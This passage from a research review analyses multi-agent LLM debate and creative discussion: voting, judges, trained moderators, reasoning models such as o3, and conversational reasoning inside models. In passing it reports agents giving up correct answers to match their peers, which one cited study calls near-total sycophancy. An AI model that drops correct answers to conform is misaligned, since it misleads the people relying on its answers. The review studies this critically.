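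| Stage | Vote right | At least one agent right | All agents agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.1 | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| After round 1 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 72.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| After round 3 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| After round 5 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 95.8 |

The vote's accuracy rose two points in the first round and barely changed after that. The later rounds mostly produced agreement. Meanwhile, the share of questions on which any agent held the right answer fell from 85.3% to 79.3%, as some agents gave up right answers.

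In these experiments, a judge model decided the outcome only when the final vote was tied. A lone agent with the right answer could therefore win only by persuading others, and the experiments did not test how well a judge would do if it could overrule a majority. In a mathematics test with another model, OLMo-3-7B, the first vote was wrong on 3% to 6% of all questions even though at least one agent had the right answer. Debate could have corrected these errors, but it lowered accuracy for every type of team.

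### Conditions for useful correction

For agents to correct one another, their first answers need to differ, and at least one should be right. Zhao and colleagues tried to arrange this by making hundreds of slightly altered copies of a model and choosing four that solved different practice questions. On 300 new mathematics problems, at least one of the four copies with the best individual scores gave a right first answer on 278. Teams chosen to complement one another reached 281 or 283, even though one of these teams included a copy that ranked 181st out of 500 in practice. In five repeated runs over a wider set of tests, complementary teams scored between 1.0 and 2.0 points higher than ordinary debate, a small but fairly consistent gain. The useful variety here is among answers to one question, which is different from variety among ideas from separate groups.

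To correct one another, agents also need claims they can check. A lone agent can use a sum, a quotation or the output of a program to show that the majority is wrong. Open-ended ideas contain some checkable claims, such as whether a city already runs a proposed deposit scheme or whether a material dissolves in seawater, and a discussion could correct mistakes about these. But agents have no comparable way to prove that one idea is more original than another.

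Finally, whoever chooses the answer should weigh the evidence, not just count supporters. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a model to do this. After each round, their moderator reads the answers of two debating agents and either asks for another round or ends the debate with a final answer. They rewarded it for stopping once an agent had proposed the right answer and for giving that answer itself. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

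| Method of choosing | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Untrained judge | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| Untrained moderator | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| Trained moderator | 57.3 | 60.8 |

The trained moderator did best with both models, while with Llama an untrained judge did barely better than voting. Voting is a weak baseline here because two agents that disagree cannot form a majority. The moderator was also trained on questions from the same sources as two of the five tests, and it may sometimes have solved a problem itself instead of choosing between the agents' answers. Still, its lead over the untrained moderator suggests that models can learn to choose well, and that prompting them to do so may not be enough.

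A simpler precaution is to save every agent's first answer and reasoning and show them to whoever makes the final choice. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of questions at the start but on only 79.3% after five rounds, so a judge that read only the last round would have a right answer to choose on fewer questions.

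## Does discussion interfere with models that already reason at length?

A reasoning model works through a problem privately before it writes anything other agents can read. By then it may already have compared several ideas, which would leave less for discussion to add. Discussion could even make the model perform worse, if messages from other agents disrupt its reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest both effects. Their evidence for smaller gains is fairly good but depends on the baseline, and their evidence for harm is weak.

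### How much o3 gained

The table shows mean creativity scores for teams of three agents with different personas. The mixed teams combined o3 at its default effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Procedure | o3, low effort | o3, high effort | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| Open | 0.307 | 0.329 | 0.283 |
| Instructed | 0.341 | 0.345 | 0.295 |
| Iterative | 0.345 | 0.343 | 0.309 |
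| Progressive | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.308 |

The best and worst procedures differed by 0.038 for o3 at low effort and 0.023 at high effort, compared with 0.096 for GPT-4.1. The o3 averages have standard errors of around 0.01. If all five procedures worked equally well, averages that uncertain would still typically spread over about 0.024, so the gap at high effort may be due to chance alone. At high effort, only instructed discussion did significantly better than no discussion (p = 0.047), which is weak evidence because it was one of four comparisons.

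Hu and colleagues call the three gaps a "dose-response relationship", in which a model that reasons more depends less on discussion. GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing o3's two effort settings is a cleaner test. In that comparison, the pattern depends on a single result, the low score for open discussion at low effort. Without open discussion, the gap would be 0.014 at low effort and 0.023 at high effort, the opposite order. These figures are also the best procedure's leads over no discussion, so extra reasoning did not reduce o3's gain from the best procedure.

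The best o3 teams also beat a single o3 agent, by 0.345 to 0.289 at low effort and 0.345 to 0.306 at high effort. These gains of 0.056 and 0.039 are similar to GPT-4.1's gain of 0.045 on the same comparison. But o3 teams that only drafted ideas and voted, without any discussion, achieved about three quarters of the gain at low effort and 40% at high effort. These shares are rough because each single-agent average comes from only about 30 ideas. GPT-4.1's no-discussion teams did worse than a single agent, so discussion had much more room to improve them.

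Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of discussion, because half of the no-discussion ideas came from agents that drafted separately. If drafting separately lowered o3's scores by the average 0.033, no-discussion teams whose agents could see one another's drafts would have averaged about 0.347 at low effort and 0.338 at high effort. The best discussion procedure would then have added nothing at low effort and 0.007 at high effort.

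Discussion did change o3's ideas, though. At high effort, progressive improvement raised novelty from 0.506 to 0.673 and lowered usefulness from 0.646 to 0.491. Open discussion lowered novelty to 0.465 and raised usefulness to 0.711. In each case, the changes in novelty and usefulness nearly cancelled out in the creativity score. Average usefulness varied more between procedures for o3 at high effort (by 0.220) than for GPT-4.1 (by 0.146), so the choice of procedure still matters to someone who values novelty over usefulness, or the reverse.

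Hu and colleagues also mention a ceiling effect. The top idea for each task scored between 0.58 and 0.77, far above o3's averages, so the rating scale was not the limit. But o3 may already have been close to the best ideas it could reliably produce.

### Conversation inside a model's reasoning

The gains may be smaller because a reasoning model already holds something like a discussion with itself, so a discussion with other agents would mostly repeat that work. As evidence, Hu and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, in which Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of conversation in the reasoning that models write before they answer.

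They collected the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. They compared these with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, standard models built on the same base models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled each text for four behaviours: asking a question and answering it, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Its labels agreed fairly well with a human rater's (average reliability coefficient 0.756).

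In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected its own assumption about which compound was involved, then considered another possible reaction and judged it unlikely. DeepSeek-V3 didn't question any of its steps on the same problem and got it wrong.

Such behaviour was much more common in the reasoning models. The share of texts in which the model asked and answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and the share in which it shifted perspective was 21.3 points higher. For QwQ-32B, the corresponding differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points. The comparisons use the same problems and adjust for length, because a longer text has more chances to contain any given behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems.

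Kim and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether conversational reasoning makes answers better, which these comparisons alone cannot show. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation and strengthened it while the model worked. Accuracy improved, partly because the change led the model to use other useful reasoning strategies more.

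The researchers also trained small models by reinforcement learning, mainly on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. The models began to question themselves and shift perspective more often, although neither behavior was rewarded. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose faster in models first trained on reasoning written as dialogue than in those first trained on monologues, particularly early on.

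This is good evidence that reasoning in a conversational style can help a model solve problems. It does not show that discussion with other agents adds less, because none of the experiments included a second agent. The idea of a "society" inside the model is also an interpretation of the text, since a model that asks a question and then answers it may just be working carefully. Most of the problems had known answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether this kind of reasoning can replace discussion of an open-ended question such as how to reduce plastic waste.

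Even if substitution occurs, a different model could still supply a fact or an approach that the first one lacks, because all the perspectives that one model simulates come from the same training. Substitution would also shrink the benefit of discussion towards zero, but it wouldn't make discussion harmful. Researchers could test substitution directly by strengthening or weakening the conversational feature in an open model and measuring how much discussion helps each time. If substitution is right, discussion should help most when the feature is weak.

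Hu and colleagues offer further evidence for internal deliberation. Features describing the path of each conversation explained 10.3% of the variation in creativity for o3 at high effort and 6.4% for GPT-4.1. The full statistical model explained 46.4% and 27.9%, but those percentages include differences between the tasks. None of these figures measure what o3 did in its private reasoning.

### The mixed teams' losses

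Hu and colleagues write in an appendix that structured discussion had negative effects in the mixed teams, which suggests that it may interfere with the models' internal reasoning. Mixed teams scored lower under all four procedures than without discussion, but the drop was only 0.004 to 0.005 for iterative refinement and progressive improvement.

In the main regression, only the drop for open discussion was statistically significant (0.030, standard error 0.014). The drop for instructed discussion was 0.019 (standard error 0.013). Open discussion is the least structured of the four procedures, so its result cannot support a claim about structured discussion.

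A second regression adds controls for speaking order and for how agents drafted their first ideas. The effect of instructed discussion is also significant there, at −0.016, but this number cannot be interpreted because a team has a speaking order exactly when it has a discussion. No regression can separate the two effects, so the software divides a single effect arbitrarily between two sets of coefficients. The coefficients for the four procedures add up to −0.0583, and so do those for the three speaking orders, as such a split produces. Hu and colleagues kept these controls out of their main regression because of this overlap.

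The losses look larger after the same correction for separate drafting that was applied to o3. With that correction, mixed teams would have averaged about 0.329 without discussion, and the four procedures would have lowered the score by 0.020 to 0.046. A real loss in the mixed teams is therefore plausible, though the published tests don't establish it.

Discussion does not seem to disturb reasoning in general, because teams made up only of o3 agents mostly did not score lower with it. At high effort, they scored at least as well under every procedure as without discussion. At low effort, they scored lower only under open discussion, by 0.024. That loss was not significant, but it was nearly as large as the mixed teams' loss, so the trouble with open discussion may have little to do with mixing models. The teams differed more clearly under instructed discussion, which lowered the mixed teams'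 score by 0.019 and raised that of the high-effort o3 teams by 0.023. The difference between those two effects is about 2.2 standard errors.

The separate ratings for novelty and usefulness also give little sign of a breakdown in reasoning. Under instructed discussion, the mixed teams' ideas became more novel (0.442 to 0.516) but much less useful (0.713 to 0.584). The agents seem to have given up too much usefulness for the added novelty. Open discussion is more likely to have done general damage, because both ratings fell in the mixed teams, which happened in no other set-up.

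### Mixing models as a rival explanation

In a team of different models, discussion lets the other models rewrite or replace the best first idea. After open discussion, a model other than o3 writes the summary in about two thirds of runs. If DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini was weaker than o3 at these tasks, discussion could lower the team's score without interfering with any model's reasoning.

Hu and colleagues do not report separate scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini working alone. But they report 179 single-agent ideas in total, about 30 per model, which suggests they tested six models or settings. So the data needed to check this explanation may already exist.

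Mixing different models can also hurt the performance of teams of standard models. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared a team of five Qwen2.5-7B agents and five Llama-3.1-8B agents with a team of ten Qwen agents. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test and method | Qwen and Llama | Qwen only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, debate | 33.7 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, each agent revises alone | 35.0 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, debate | 48.3 | 60.7 |
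| MMLU-Hard, each agent revises alone | 51.7 | 66.7 |

Neither of these models reasons at length, and the mixed team did about as badly when its agents never read one another's work. Weaker members can evidently lower a team's score through their votes alone. But Hu and colleagues' mixed creative teams did well when they only drafted and voted, so if weaker agents hurt those teams, they must have done so by rewriting ideas.

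A few experiments could separate the two explanations:

| Experiment | Prediction if discussion disturbs reasoning | Prediction if mixing is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of only DeepSeek-R1 or only Gemini | Discussion lowers scores | Discussion does not lower scores |
| Mixed teams of standard models | Discussion does not lower scores | Discussion lowers scores |
| The same mixed team with long reasoning switched off | The loss disappears | The loss remains |
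| Open discussion in which the strongest model always writes the summary | The loss remains | The loss shrinks |

The third experiment needs models that can answer with or without a long reasoning phase. It would also help to replace the other agents' messages with equally long messages about a different task. If scores fell just as much, the cause would be the extra reading and not what the other agents wrote.

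All these tests would need more data than Hu and colleagues collected. Creativity scores within a condition have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, so an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.03 would require about 175 ideas per condition. The mixed no-discussion baseline had 60.

### Debate with a reasoning model

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their comparison of debate and self-correction using ten copies of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and 100 questions from each benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

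| Method | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Vote on ten first answers | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Each agent revises alone, then vote | 73.6 | 87.0 |
| Debate, then vote | 72.0 | 90.0 |

Debate did slightly worse than an immediate vote on mathematics and somewhat better on the academic questions, but each test had only 100 questions, so neither difference is reliable. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored five percentage points higher than one agent but used 14.6 times as many tokens (21,472 per question against 1,473).

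Agents using the reasoning model changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers per round, while the standard models in the main experiments changed 20% to 70%. On MMLU-Hard, most of these changes were improvements. In the first exchange, agents changed about 3.3% of all answers from wrong to right and about 0.6% from right to wrong. If 85% of their answers were right initially, they corrected about a fifth of their wrong answers and abandoned fewer than 1% of their right ones. Standard models on the same test corrected a similar share of wrong answers (16% to 19%) but abandoned 13% to 21% of their right ones. Long reasoning may therefore protect an agent from bad advice without preventing it from using good advice, although one model and 100 questions are not enough to establish that.

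Bertalanič and Fortuna are more pessimistic, because after each exchange 93.8% to 97.4% of the agents held the answer most common among their peers, which they describe as near-total sycophancy. But agents that agreed from the start would also score high on this measure. On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten first answers was right on 75% of questions and the vote was right on 73%, so better discussion of those answers could have added only two points. On MMLU-Hard, the same figures were 93% and 86%, and debate gained four of the seven possible points. A shortage of useful disagreement explains the small effect on mathematics at least as well as conformity does.

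### Variety and room to reason

The research-proposal experiments of Chen and colleagues also hint at interference. In their plots, DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, appeared to produce more varied proposals when the procedure had more structure. But o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, produced less varied proposals when its agents worked in subgroups. Chen and colleagues suggest that coordinating with other agents disrupts o1-mini's internal deliberation.

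However, the personas differed between the combinations, and Chen and colleagues call the plot illustrative. Their test with matched personas used only DeepSeek-V3, and having agents write alone first did not increase variety there. The idea that reading disturbed o1-mini's reasoning also fits the procedure poorly, because subgroups limit how much agents read of one another's work and so should have helped.

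Discussion could also hurt a reasoning model by taking up the space it needs to think. *Think More or Read More?* expresses this tradeoff as a formula:

accuracy = p × g^k / (g^k + g₀^k)

Here p is the best accuracy the model can reach, g is the number of tokens left for its own reasoning, g₀ is the typical length of a solution, and k sets how sharply accuracy rises around that length. Models that need longer solutions can lose more accuracy when messages from other agents take up space. As an invented example, suppose k is 3 and messages reduce the available space from 5,000 tokens to 3,000. A model that typically needs 300 tokens stays above 99% of its best accuracy, while one that needs 3,000 falls from 82% of its best to 50%.

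In the paper's tests of five open models on questions with known answers, voting without debate matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons. The gap was largest when space was tight and nearly disappeared when there was plenty. Limited space probably doesn't explain the mixed teams' losses on creative tasks, because their models can handle more than 100,000 tokens and a discussion of 30 or 60 short turns uses only a small part of that.

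*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), another broad comparison, found little sign that reasoning changes the value of multi-agent methods. The methods it compared include a debate between two agents before a judge. It measured cost and accuracy with the models' thinking mode switched off, then found the same patterns under an automatic thinking setting.

Nobody appears to have compared the open, instructed, iterative and progressive procedures on models released in 2026. Researchers have tested newer models with other procedures, such as Mo and colleagues' expert panel, which helped the smallest model most. This is consistent with stronger models having less to gain, but Mo and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not the same model with different amounts of reasoning.
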